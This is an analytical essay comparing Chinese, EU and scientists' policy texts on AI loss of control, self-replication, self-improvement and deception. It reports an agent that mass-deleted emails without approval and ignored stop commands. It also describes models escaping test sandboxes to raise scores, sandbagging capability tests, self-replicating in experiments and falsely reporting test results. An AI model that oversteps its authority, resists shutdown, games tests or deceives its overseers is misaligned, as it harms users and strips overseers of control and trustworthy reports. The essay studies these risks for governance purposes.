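In 2024, Framework 1.0 had a single sentence about AI systems escaping human control. By September 2026, TC260 had a governing principle on the subject, a box of examples and a nine-page appendix on AI agents. By then, China's president had also raised the subject in public. These texts are easier to compare with Western ones if "autonomy" is split into three problems that most of the documents don't separate.

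### Three problems that share a name

*当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (Cui, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a mishap from February 2026. A company executive connected an agent called OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the agent compressed its record of the conversation, lost the instruction, and started deleting emails in bulk. The executive told it to stop several times, but it didn't stop immediately, and the executive finally had to switch off the computer by hand.

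Part of the problem was that the agent acted without approval. This is dangerous when an action could do serious harm or is hard to undo. In other cases it can be acceptable, since an agent that asked before every click would save no time.

Worse, the agent didn't stop when told to. The off switch still worked, but it would have helped less if the agent had been running on a server elsewhere.

Nothing in the account suggests that the agent also tried to gather resources or influence, such as by collecting passwords or renting servers, which is a separate problem. A model could collect passwords it has no use for while obeying every instruction, and a share-trading program could make thousands of unapproved decisions a day but stop as soon as someone pressed a button. A rule against one of these problems could easily miss the other two.

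Apollo Research, which tests AI models, instead sorts loss of control by degree, into "Deviation", "Bounded" and "Strict" forms. These categories are useful for planning, but most clauses in official texts would be impossible to sort this way because officials rarely specify how much harm they have in mind.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of 失控 (loss of control) in Chinese writing on AI. According to the researchers, the word in general usage can mean that a thing no longer works by the rules or as people wish, or that people have lost the ability to manage it. A faulty machine that anyone can unplug is 失控 only in the first sense.

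### The clauses side by side

The table gives the main clause on autonomy from each text, in order of date.

| Date | Text | Short quotation | Main verb | Problem covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control") | Ensure | Control in general | 2 |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | May arise; encourage | Control in general | 2 |
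| Mar 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing | "unduly increase its power and influence" | No AI system should | Gathering power | 3 |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Assess and mitigate | Can't be stopped; gathering power | 2 |
| July 2025 | 2025 Action Plan | 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") | None | None specified | 0 |
| Sept 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "preventing loss of control" | Prevent | Control in general | 2 |
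| July 2026 | Xi's Shanghai speech | "forestall loss of control" | Refine; ensure | Control in general | 2 |
| Sept 2026 | Framework 3.0 | 防范失控 ("preventing loss of control") | Prevent; ensure | All three | 2 |

Six of the eight texts score 2, but they differ a good deal in how much they commit anyone to.

The Bletchley Declaration is the vaguest of the six texts. It lists "issues of control" among the substantial risks of frontier AI, which by itself would score 1. It scores 2 only because it also encourages developers to be open about their plans for preventing such issues. Neither passage describes anything a system might do, so a government could have agreed to both without deciding whether they covered a model that ignores a shutdown command.

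China's Initiative, announced two weeks earlier, is slightly more direct. Besides listing controllability among four qualities, it gives research and development bodies a duty to keep AI under human control at all times. It doesn't explain what that control would consist of.

The 2025 Action Plan is weaker than the Initiative on human control. "Safe and controllable" is one of its guiding principles, but it doesn't specify who controls what, and its section on safety covers risk assessment, testing, data protection and misuse. MIRI quotes the plan's call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". That framework counts as a measure, but it isn't aimed at systems that people can't control, so the plan scores 0 for autonomy.

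The Beijing statement contains the only prohibition in the table: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." It covers only gathering power, so a model that didn't shut down when told to but sought no extra influence wouldn't break it. "Unduly" is also hard to apply. An agent that reserves extra computing time to finish a job has increased its power a little, and the clause can't score 4 because it gives no way to tell when an increase becomes undue.

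The EU Code has the clearest definition of loss of control, which is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible sources of that risk includes misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking behaviour. Power-seeking is therefore one way people could lose control of a model, rather than the danger itself. The list doesn't include merely acting without approval, which is sensible because much ordinary software does that.

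A signatory that judged this risk unacceptable would have to hold the model back, which could justify a score of 3. But the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the Code doesn't rule out any particular loss-of-control behaviour in advance, so 2 seems right. Loss of control also appears in policies written for developers. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which METR hosts, lists it as one of four primary risks, alongside cyber offence, CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation.

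*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that existing regulation doesn't define loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. For AI that a company uses internally, the paper defines it as the point when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that the AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure or tests in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit is a useful addition because a developer who needs a week to shut a system down doesn't really control it if the damage takes an hour.

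Framework 3.0 comes closest to the EU's wording and is the only text in the table to cover all three problems. TC260 warns, under a heading on behaviour that departs from expectations, that a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards and refuse users' instructions. The box with the shutdown example also mentions models that broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

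The committee concludes that such behaviour creates new difficulties for AI's controllability in operation, its "interruptibility" (可中断性) and the validity of safety tests. Interruptibility is much easier to test than controllability, because a tester can press stop and time the response.

These passages name risks, so they score 1. The fifth governing principle raises the framework's score to 2 because it calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks" such as agents' behaviour going out of control. Elsewhere in the principles, TC260 calls for research on agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, so the committee presumably doesn't think such norms exist yet, despite the statement the scientists signed in Beijing.

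### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

In July 2023, three months before the Initiative, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries should ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He also wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's memo. His remarks deal with stopping a system more directly than the Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan or Xi's speech, so China's statements did not progress steadily from vague talk of controllability in 2023 to Xi's plain warning in 2026.

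In his 2026 speech, Xi used the same Chinese words for keeping AI "always under human control" as the 2023 Initiative had nearly three years earlier. Yunnan's foreign affairs office posted the Chinese text of the speech alongside the English.

The new element was 失控 ("loss of control"), which appears near the end of Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*, some way after the part on security. Xi told the conference that, with AI advancing so quickly, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The link is closer in the Chinese, where the faster the technology advances, the more promptly those measures need improving.

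Guo Jiakun used nearly the same wording at the foreign ministry briefing on 15 September, according to PTI, with "promptly strengthen safeguards" in place of "constantly refine measures". He was almost certainly repeating Xi, so his remark shouldn't count as a separate endorsement.

The security part of the speech also covers more than the usual quotation suggests. Xi called for systems to keep AI under human control and, in the next sentence, for countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese objection to American technology controls. A foreign government that welcomed the call for human control would still have to respond to that objection.

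Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's forum that Xi had warned about loss of control before the speech, at a Politburo study session in January 2026. That warning was about future technologies in general.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks the prominence of safety in the remarks is significant, because Chinese leaders used to mention it last when discussing AI, if at all. She thinks officials could treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but not once Chinese models approached the frontier. That fits the timing, though she leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

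TC260 used the term before Xi did, although such vocabulary usually passes from leader to committee. Its Framework 2.0, published ten months before Xi's speech on AI, introduced a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control that Framework 1.0 lacked. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called the shift towards keeping technology under human control a "major leap". His commentary appeared on the CAC's website. Xi's speechwriters didn't necessarily take the term from TC260, since both may have drawn on the same advisers.

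CAICT, a body close to the government, gave loss of control "medium-low priority" in a report described in an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. CAICT judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. A later issue, published on 10 September 2026, reported in its headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. Framework 3.0 came out four days later.

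Over these three years, increasingly senior people used the language and TC260's descriptions became more exact, but the wording hardly changed in strength. The Initiative already scored 2 in 2023, and Xi's speech also scores 2.

### Rules for agents

In 2026, Chinese officials wrote about control in most detail when dealing with AI agents. On 8 May, the CAC and other departments issued implementation opinions (实施意见) on the use and development of agents. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis for companies, describes the opinions as a policy document rather than a law. The document contains governing principles, "bottom line" safety requirements and a scheme for classifying agents by type and risk level.

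In July, around the time of the World AI Conference, the CAC released an initiative on the global governance of agents. Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's forum that the initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which she reads as part of an appeal to countries outside the West. The heading is discouraging for anyone hoping for a common prohibition, because a red line is useful only if countries apply the same version of it.

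The agent appendix of Framework 3.0 is more practical. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, lists its main requirements. Each agent must have its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of the person it works for. It may have only the access its task needs ("least privilege"), and a person must approve high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it must withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running.

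The article compares this to managing staff, with stages for hiring, delegation, sign-off and departure. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent could look up orders under its own name but not open the payroll, and it would need an employee's approval before paying a large refund. Once the shop replaced the agent, the agent's password would stop working.

Each of these controls relates to one of the three problems. Human approval deals with unauthorised action, and least privilege makes it harder for an agent to gather resources. Withdrawing credentials and clearing leftover processes help ensure that an agent has actually stopped. These controls are less help against a model that is trying to evade them, the case described in the framework's box on unexpected behaviour.

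According to Cui, Chinese companies and research institutes began work on two standards for AI agents at a conference in Shanghai in September 2026. One covers agents' identity and authorisation, and the other covers their safety while running. Under the identity standard, an agent's permissions would switch on when a task needs them and lapse when the task ends.

The nearest Western counterpart is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, a Chinese article on when companies should require human approval, summarises the guidance. The agencies warn that outside data can contain hidden instructions that redirect an agent, and they advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, particularly to sensitive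 data or critical systems.

The Chinese and Western guidance agree closely on least privilege, a standard rule of computer security that is much older than AI agents. The agreement probably reflects the training that security engineers everywhere receive more than any shared view of how dangerous AI could become.

Singapore, which belongs to neither camp, recommends similar controls. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* describes a framework in which each agent has a traceable identity linked to an accountable person and can use only the tools and data it needs. The framework itself, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's regulator IMDA, calls for meaningful human control but acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent once there are many of them.

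This is also a problem for the approval requirement in Framework 3.0. Mondaq's article on approvals warns that if companies ask for consent too often, staff will get tired and approve requests mechanically. It recommends requiring approval only for risky actions, which the software should block until someone agrees. A written instruction to the agent isn't enough, because the agent may lose it or misread it, as OpenClaw did.

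### Where the overlap is strong

Framework 3.0 and the EU Code overlap strongly on systems that can't be stopped. Both concern a model that people can no longer correct or shut down, and both attribute this to the model's own behaviour. Each scores 2. This is a clear change from early 2024, when Siddiqui and his colleagues found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about this. Xi's speech and the Bletchley Declaration are compatible with this shared meaning but too general to confirm it.

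The wording on gathering resources overlaps moderately. TC260's Framework 3.0 refers to system permissions and outside resources, which a technician can look for in a log. The Beijing scientists' statement refers to power and influence, and the EU text to power-seeking, which could include persuading people or making them dependent on the system. A model that persuaded a company's directors to support it, without using a password, might come under the Western wording but not under this passage of Framework 3.0.

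The texts overlap strongly in what they recommend for agents that act without approval, but less in the reasons they give. The Five Eyes agencies wrote as cybersecurity authorities advising organisations that use agents. TC260 gives similar advice, but in a document that also describes AI escaping human control altogether.

None of the Chinese government or intergovernmental texts goes beyond calling for measures. "Ensure that AI is always under human control" implies that losing control must never happen, but it falls short of a ban because Chinese officials use 确保 ("ensure") for goals of all kinds, and the sentence doesn't specify what a developer may not build or release. The statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons is firmer, but it limits what governments may hand over to AI rather than what an AI system may do.

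The approval requirement in Framework 3.0 is closer to a prohibition, because an agent that carried out a high-risk operation without consent would be acting against the guidance. But the requirement is advice to whoever runs the agent, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

The firmest Chinese wording on autonomy comes from people who don't speak for the state. Mondaq's article advises that companies should in principle forbid agents to delete logs, alter audit records or raise their own permissions. In *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, a *China Youth Daily* report on the 2026 China National Computer Congress, Li Xinling (2026) describes a speaker who proposed "four noes" for AI. Three of them concern control: an AI system may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, use resources but not expand them on its own, and call on tools but not widen its own permissions.

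These limits would score 3. They are easier to check than the Beijing scientists' line on power, because an engineer can see whether an agent's permissions have grown and whether anyone approved the change.

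## What the texts say about self-replication and self-improvement

Of the main texts, only the IDAIS statement, which scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, prohibits self-replication or self-improvement. It says that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". A company trying to obey it would need to know what the scientists meant by "copy", "able" and "approval".

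### Copies, abilities and approval

A model that moves its own weights to an outside server has plainly copied itself. When demand for a chatbot rises, server software also starts more instances of it without anyone approving each one, but the rule probably doesn't apply there because the model isn't doing the copying. It's less clear whether the rule applies when an AI agent splits a long job among several helpers that run on the same model. The agent has then started new copies of itself, and a strict reader could count that as self-replication.

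IDAIS does not specify how close an inexact copy's abilities must be to the original's to count as "similar". For example, a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers might have most of the larger one's abilities, but it is unclear whether it would count.

The word "able" makes the rule stricter because it covers what a system could do, whereas the same statement's line on power seeking covers the actions a system takes. A model that could copy itself but never had would already break the rule. An advantage is that developers can test for an ability before they release a model, though the rule also applies to models that behave well.

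The World Economic Forum (2025) connects its proposal for "behavioural red lines" to the Beijing statement, but its example is systems "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". A developer could comply with that version by ensuring that the model never replicated itself without authorization, even if it was capable of doing so.

The approval requirement is even harder to interpret. Read literally, the Beijing rule requires both approval and assistance, so a person who told a model to copy itself and did nothing else would have approved the copying without assisting it. The rule also doesn't specify who may approve or how often approval is needed. If any user can approve, a criminal could give a downloaded model permission to copy itself. A single approval could also cover a training run in which software makes thousands of changes.

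The scientists' phrase about new systems suggests why replication and improvement are treated together. An AI system that trains another equally capable system has more or less reproduced, and one that trains a more capable system has improved on itself, so there is no natural boundary between the two. Both can also undo safety checks. Shutting down the original does not stop a copy on an unknown server, and an improved model may not behave like the version that was tested.

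Even so, combining self-replication and self-improvement in one rule probably makes governments less likely to adopt it. No developer needs models that copy themselves without permission, but AI companies increasingly rely on AI to improve AI.

IDAIS would require developers to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the line. Its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers must show this to their own country's authorities. If the rule is about ability, developers have to prove that a model can't do something. A failed attempt in a laboratory is weak evidence of that, because the same model might succeed with better tools.

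### TC260 from 2019 to 2026

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, raised self-improvement long before the scientists met in Beijing. In a 2019 white paper on AI safety, the committee worried that the "autonomy" of algorithms could lead to "self-improvement", and that "emergence" (涌现性), meaning abilities or behaviour that nobody designed, could make algorithms harder to understand. It may have taken these ideas from foreign writing, but not from the joint statements of 2023 and 2024, which came later.

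On 29 February 2024, ten days before the Beijing meeting, TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually known as TC260-003. It applies to companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China. The committee told them to exercise caution with systems that might be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify".

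In the same sentence, TC260 separately tells companies to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. It therefore mentions self-replication alongside long-term risks but does not explicitly call it one. "Self-modify" is broader than "self-improve", because a model that changes itself may get worse.

Zhipu AI helped draft TC260-003, and its chief executive signed the scientists' statement the following month.

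TC260-003 had more practical force than any of the later frameworks. Companies that filed a service with the regulator had to assess it against the document's ninth chapter and submit a report. But that chapter covers training data, the content a model generates, and the questions it refuses to answer, so a company could pass without checking whether its model could copy itself. The clause scores 1 on the force scale because "exercise caution" requires no particular action.

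In May 2024, less than three months after the clause appeared, the government circulated the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft national standard based on TC260-003. The draft's main text left out self-replication and, as Siddiqui and his colleagues noticed, the reference to chemical and biological weapons. The general section that had contained the clause was now an overview of the "key issues that generative AI services currently face", such as data security and personal information.

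The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and does not restore the clause. It lists 31 safety risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to giving unhelpful answers about medicine.

The standard sets numerical thresholds for those risks. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse. TC260, which proposed and administers the standard, has not written a similar threshold for self-replication.

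Self-replication may have been dropped from the standard because the standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion, and a rule about models copying themselves doesn't fit well there. TC260 hadn't lost interest in the subject, since it returned to it in Framework 1.0, four months after the draft. But the change moved self-replication from a document that regulators use to assess companies into guidance they don't have to follow.

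Framework 1.0 named self-replication as something AI might do in the future, and Framework 2.0 kept it as a risk, but neither prohibited it.

By September 2026, TC260 was describing self-improvement as part of a current trend. The preface to Framework 3.0, in the official English that MIRI quotes, refers to "a self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. The committee adds that whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance".

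The Chinese text is just as firm that the trend has begun. TC260 uses 已显现出 ("has already shown"), where it had previously written about what could not be ruled out. The text is a little softer on what to do, stating that the matter "needs" attention and vigilance (需要予以关注和警惕). It scores 1, the same as the 2019 white paper, because it names no actor and no measure.

TC260's concern in the preface also differs from the scientists' concern in the Beijing statement, which is about a system that improves itself without permission. TC260 is worried about a whole technology moving faster than people can follow, which could happen even if somebody had approved every step.

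### The Western texts

The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither self-replication nor self-improvement. It singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and self-replication would have to come under "issues of control". So the only one of these texts that both the American and Chinese governments have accepted contains no wording for a ban on either behaviour.

The United States had gone further on its own a few days earlier. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required developers of the largest models to report the results of certain safety tests to the government, including tests of whether the models could replicate themselves.

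The EU Code lists both self-replication and self-improvement among the ways people could lose control of a model. METR's example policy, which draws mainly on the Code, lists the two separately, then adds "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The addition is close to the scientists' phrase about new systems of similar or greater abilities. It also covers a model that improves some other model, which the word "self-improvement" might not cover.

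| Date | Text | Danger named | What the clause does | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TC260 white paper | Self-improvement | Names a possible effect of autonomy | 1 |
| Oct 2023 | Biden's executive order | Self-replication | Requires reports of test results | 2 |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Neither | Nothing | 0 |
| Feb 2024 | TC260-003 | Self-replication, self-modification | Asks companies for caution | 1 |
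| Mar 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing | Both | Forbids the ability without approval and assistance | 3 |
| Sept 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Self-replication | Names a future risk | 1 |
| Apr 2025 | National standard that followed TC260-003 | Neither | Nothing | 0 |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Both | Has companies assess and mitigate the risk | 2 |
| Sept 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Self-replication | Names a risk | 1 |
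| Sept 2026 | Framework 3.0, preface | Recursive self-improvement | Calls for attention and vigilance | 1 |

The scientists forbid self-replication and self-improvement, European officials and their experts ask companies to manage the risk, and TC260, the Chinese committee, asks people to monitor it. The scientists and TC260 differ more here than on human control, where Framework 3.0 scored a 2.

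TC260 and the EU Code overlap moderately in meaning on self-replication. Both treat it as a way people could lose control, but neither defines a copy, so there's no way to tell whether a hard case would be classified the same way under both. The overlap on self-improvement is also moderate. Both cover AI that improves AI, but Framework 3.0's preface is about the pace of change, whereas the Code is about particular models that people can't direct or stop.

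### Whether models can already copy themselves

IDAIS wanted tests for its red lines before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. Nine months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had already crossed the red line on self-replication.

In December 2024, Pan Xudong and three colleagues published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two models that anyone could download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let the models plan and run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success only if it ended with a separate, working copy. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

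In a larger 2025 study, the group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. One of the successful models was small enough to run on a personal computer.

With only ten trials per model, the success rates are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent for Alibaba's model, which succeeded nine times, and from about 19 to 81 per cent for Meta's, which succeeded five times. These ranges overlap a great deal, so the experiment doesn't establish that Alibaba's model is better at copying itself. Both models could do it, though, and that is what matters for a red line.

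A more serious objection is that the experiment was too easy. The models already had access to their own weights, and nobody was trying to stop them. Copying files and starting a program is routine for a coding assistant. To escape from a company, a model would also have to get its weights past the company's security, find a computer to run on, and avoid being noticed. The weights of these two models were also public, so anyone could download another copy.

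The researchers also told the models to replicate, so the main result is weak evidence about whether a model would try it unprompted. But I don't think this objection holds against the red line as the scientists worded it.

The Beijing rule covers what a system is able to do, and the normal way to test that is to ask the system to do it. The researchers had approved the copying but did not assist it, so on a literal reading, both models violated the rule.

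Pan Xudong and his co-author Yang Min are very likely two of the drafters of the 2025 national standard, since both names appear in its list of drafters and Fudan was one of the drafting organisations. If so, two of the drafters had published a warning about self-replication four months before the government issued the standard, which has no clause on the subject.

*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into stages, from obtaining money and computing power to keeping a copy running for a long time. The researchers tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine for the hardest versions of the tasks. The researchers concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat, but that models were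 improving quickly.

Those scores are more modest than they look, because they measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time will score about 52 per cent on this measure (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.52). A 7 per cent success rate could still be enough for a model that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one that people would catch after its first failure.

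At the end of 2025, the institute reported success rates on its replication tests of about 5 per cent for models from 2023 and 60 per cent for the best models of 2025. The tests took place in controlled settings, and newer models have come out since, so the figures are a poor guide to what the latest models could do.

The Fudan and British results don't contradict each other. Fudan's models could make a working copy when nothing stood in the way, while the British researchers asked whether a model could manage the whole process against some resistance. A government that adopted the scientists' wording would have to choose between these tests, and by Fudan's it would already be banning models that people can download for nothing. (The Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own tests and thresholds for replication, so there isn't a single Chinese method either.)

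### A ban on something laboratories do every day

In 2026 leading AI laboratories reported that AI was doing much of their development work. This doesn't necessarily break the Beijing rule. If engineers choose the goals, review the code and decide when to train the next model, they have given both approval and assistance.

The word "able" is again the problem. A model that could also do the engineers' part would break the rule even if the engineers were still doing it themselves. As AI gets better at research, the rule would forbid more models, however carefully the company supervised them.

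"Improve" is also too broad, because it covers systems that nobody at the Beijing meeting was worried about. A program that learns chess by playing against itself gets better for hours without anyone stepping in, and an online shop may retrain its recommendation system every night.

Supporters of a red line on self-improvement want it because it would apply early, before a system far exceeds people in ability. After that point, separate bans on copying itself or helping with weapons might do little to restrain the system, so stopping the process that leads to it would be more useful. This is a good reason to keep self-improvement on the list, but it doesn't make the 2024 wording workable.

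METR's example policy, written in August 2025, shows what a company might accept instead. A model reaches the policy's threshold for AI research ability if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. METR makes clear that the EU Code doesn't prescribe this threshold. If laboratories' accounts of their own work are right, some models have probably passed it.

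The company would not have to stop after passing this threshold, but it would need strong protection against theft of the model's weights, including by the model itself. It would also have to tell governments and the public about the model's research abilities. Before using the model internally, it would limit what the model can do and record the model's changes to code and data. It would also need a written argument that the model won't sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration, approved by a governance board and an outside organisation.

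These are conditions for going ahead, so they would score 2. They are much more specific than anything TC260 has published on self-improvement, and easier to reconcile with what laboratories do. They also largely let the company decide the pace of progress. It would watch for acceleration and, "if necessary", try to coordinate with others on a pace that isn't extreme.

A ban that both sides could state plainly would need to be narrower than the Beijing line. It would apply only to frontier models and to gains in general ability, which leaves out the chess program and the online shop. It would forbid an act, such as training or releasing a more capable successor without approval, because a ban on the ability to self-improve would cover models that laboratories already use. It would also have to specify who approves, when, and on what information, because an engineer's approval of a change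 that nobody at the company understands would be only nominal.

The wording on replication needs less revision than the wording on self-improvement. A rule against models copying themselves to computers where the developer hasn't authorised them to run would still allow server software, helper agents and laboratory tests. It would place almost no burden on companies, which is a good reason to separate it from self-improvement.

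Even a well-drafted approval rule for self-improvement would fail to address much of what worries TC260. A company could properly approve every new model and still develop models faster than outsiders could check them. To prevent that, governments would need to limit the speed of development, or at least set a point at which it must wait for outside testing. Neither the scientists' red line nor the preface to Framework 3.0 includes such a limit or waiting point.

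## What the texts say about deception by AI systems

A ban on self-replication only works if tests can show which models are capable of it. A model that can deceive its testers makes those tests unreliable, so deception is dangerous in itself and also makes the other red lines harder to enforce. But many clauses that mention deception are about faked videos and invented news, which are a different problem.

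### Two kinds of deception

Suppose a swindler uses an AI system to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuades an accountant to transfer money. The system has done what its user wanted, and the accountant is the victim. Now suppose a developer tests a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and the model recognises the test and deliberately gives wrong answers to seem harmless. The public has seen nothing false, but the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

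People could call both of these "deceptive AI", but the clauses can be sorted by whom the deception misleads and about what. The accountant was misled about the world, and the developer about its own system.

The Bletchley Declaration notes possible risks from "the capability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content", and it also mentions disinformation. It scores 0 for deception of overseers because it does not explicitly mention AI systems deceiving the people who oversee them. A model hiding its abilities could arguably come under the declaration's "issues of control", but governments could agree to the text without accepting that reading.

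TC260's Framework 1.0 also addresses only deception through AI-generated content. It warns about unlabelled content that misleads users and realistic fakes that get past face and voice recognition.

In a September 2026 article, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the first is that "hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply. The other five are cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. In HK01's summary, none of the six concerns a model that misleads its developers or escapes their control. The article is therefore weaker evidence of official worry about runaway AI than the Straits Times suggested when it listed the article among the signs of that worry.

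The clause in TC260-003 on systems that might "deceive humans" is harder to classify, because those humans could be customers or engineers. The phrase appears next to self-replication and self-modification, so it probably refers to a system acting on its own. If so, a Chinese institutional text briefly mentioned deception of overseers shortly before the scientists met in Beijing.

A few cases fit neither kind. In one, an AI system misled another AI system rather than an overseer or the public. Slides from CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, refer to a chess game in which DeepSeek's model persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, found the anecdote in the slides.

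Ordinary mistakes cause the coder more trouble. If a model falsely reports that its code passed every test, the coder can't tell from the report alone whether the model hid a failure or was wrong, as language models often are.

### The Beijing line

The IDAIS statement from the March 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing lists deception last among its five red lines. It states that no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four.

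"Cause to misunderstand" is well chosen because it describes an effect, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a model meant to mislead anyone, or settle whether models can have intentions at all. But the rule could also cover a model that is merely erratic, if its behaviour kept leading testers to the wrong conclusion.

The wording covers deception of designers and regulators, but not of independent evaluators, customers or the public. A model that was open with its developer but hid its abilities from a university laboratory would comply, unless the laboratory was working for a regulator. The word "consistently" also allows a model that only occasionally deceives its testers.

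The reference to the other four lines narrows the rule much further. An agent that deleted a customer's files and then hid what it had done would not break the rule, because deleting files isn't on the list. If governments left self-improvement out of a treaty because laboratories depend on it, a model could also mislead regulators about its ability to improve itself without breaking the rule. Where another line is vague, such as the one on "unduly" increasing power, the deception line is equally vague.

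The phrase "preceding red lines" creates a smaller drafting problem. IDAIS described its list as incomplete and planned to add to it, but read literally, the deception rule wouldn't apply to a sixth red line that came after it.

Tying the Beijing rule on deception to the other rules sensibly limits its scope, so it does not cover a model that bluffs at poker or plays a liar in a story. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had a similar limit. The United States and the Soviet Union each undertook not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification of that treaty, but neither promised to be open about everything else it was doing.

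Developers would mostly use tests to show that their systems stay within the other four lines, and the deception line protects the reliability of those tests. It would therefore be odd for governments to adopt any of the four without it. How to test whether a system can fool tests is a separate problem.

### The Shanghai statement

The Beijing statement treated deception as something to prevent, but by July 2025 the scientists who met in Shanghai thought it had begun. Their statement asserts that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to IDAIS's summary, it supports this with several examples and case studies of existing systems.

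A month earlier Andrew Yao, one of the signatories, had still described deception in the future tense. He warned that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", in the translation that MIRI quotes.

Claims about "capability" and "propensity" need different evidence. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that many of the most worrying cases come from staged experiments. Researchers give a model a goal and some tools, then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to avoid oversight. A model that lies or sabotages a task in these tests is clearly capable of doing so. How often it would do so in ordinary use depends on how often ordinary use resembles the experiment, so the evidence available in July 2025 supported claims about capability better than claims about propensity.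 The claims about propensity may still be right, because with millions of people using a model, unusual situations will occur, and staged tests are the only way to study them beforehand.

The statement makes three requests. First, governments should require safety assurance from developers, which means rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to make a model misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. Second, the international community should establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for things AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Third, there should be research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't have to add safety afterwards.

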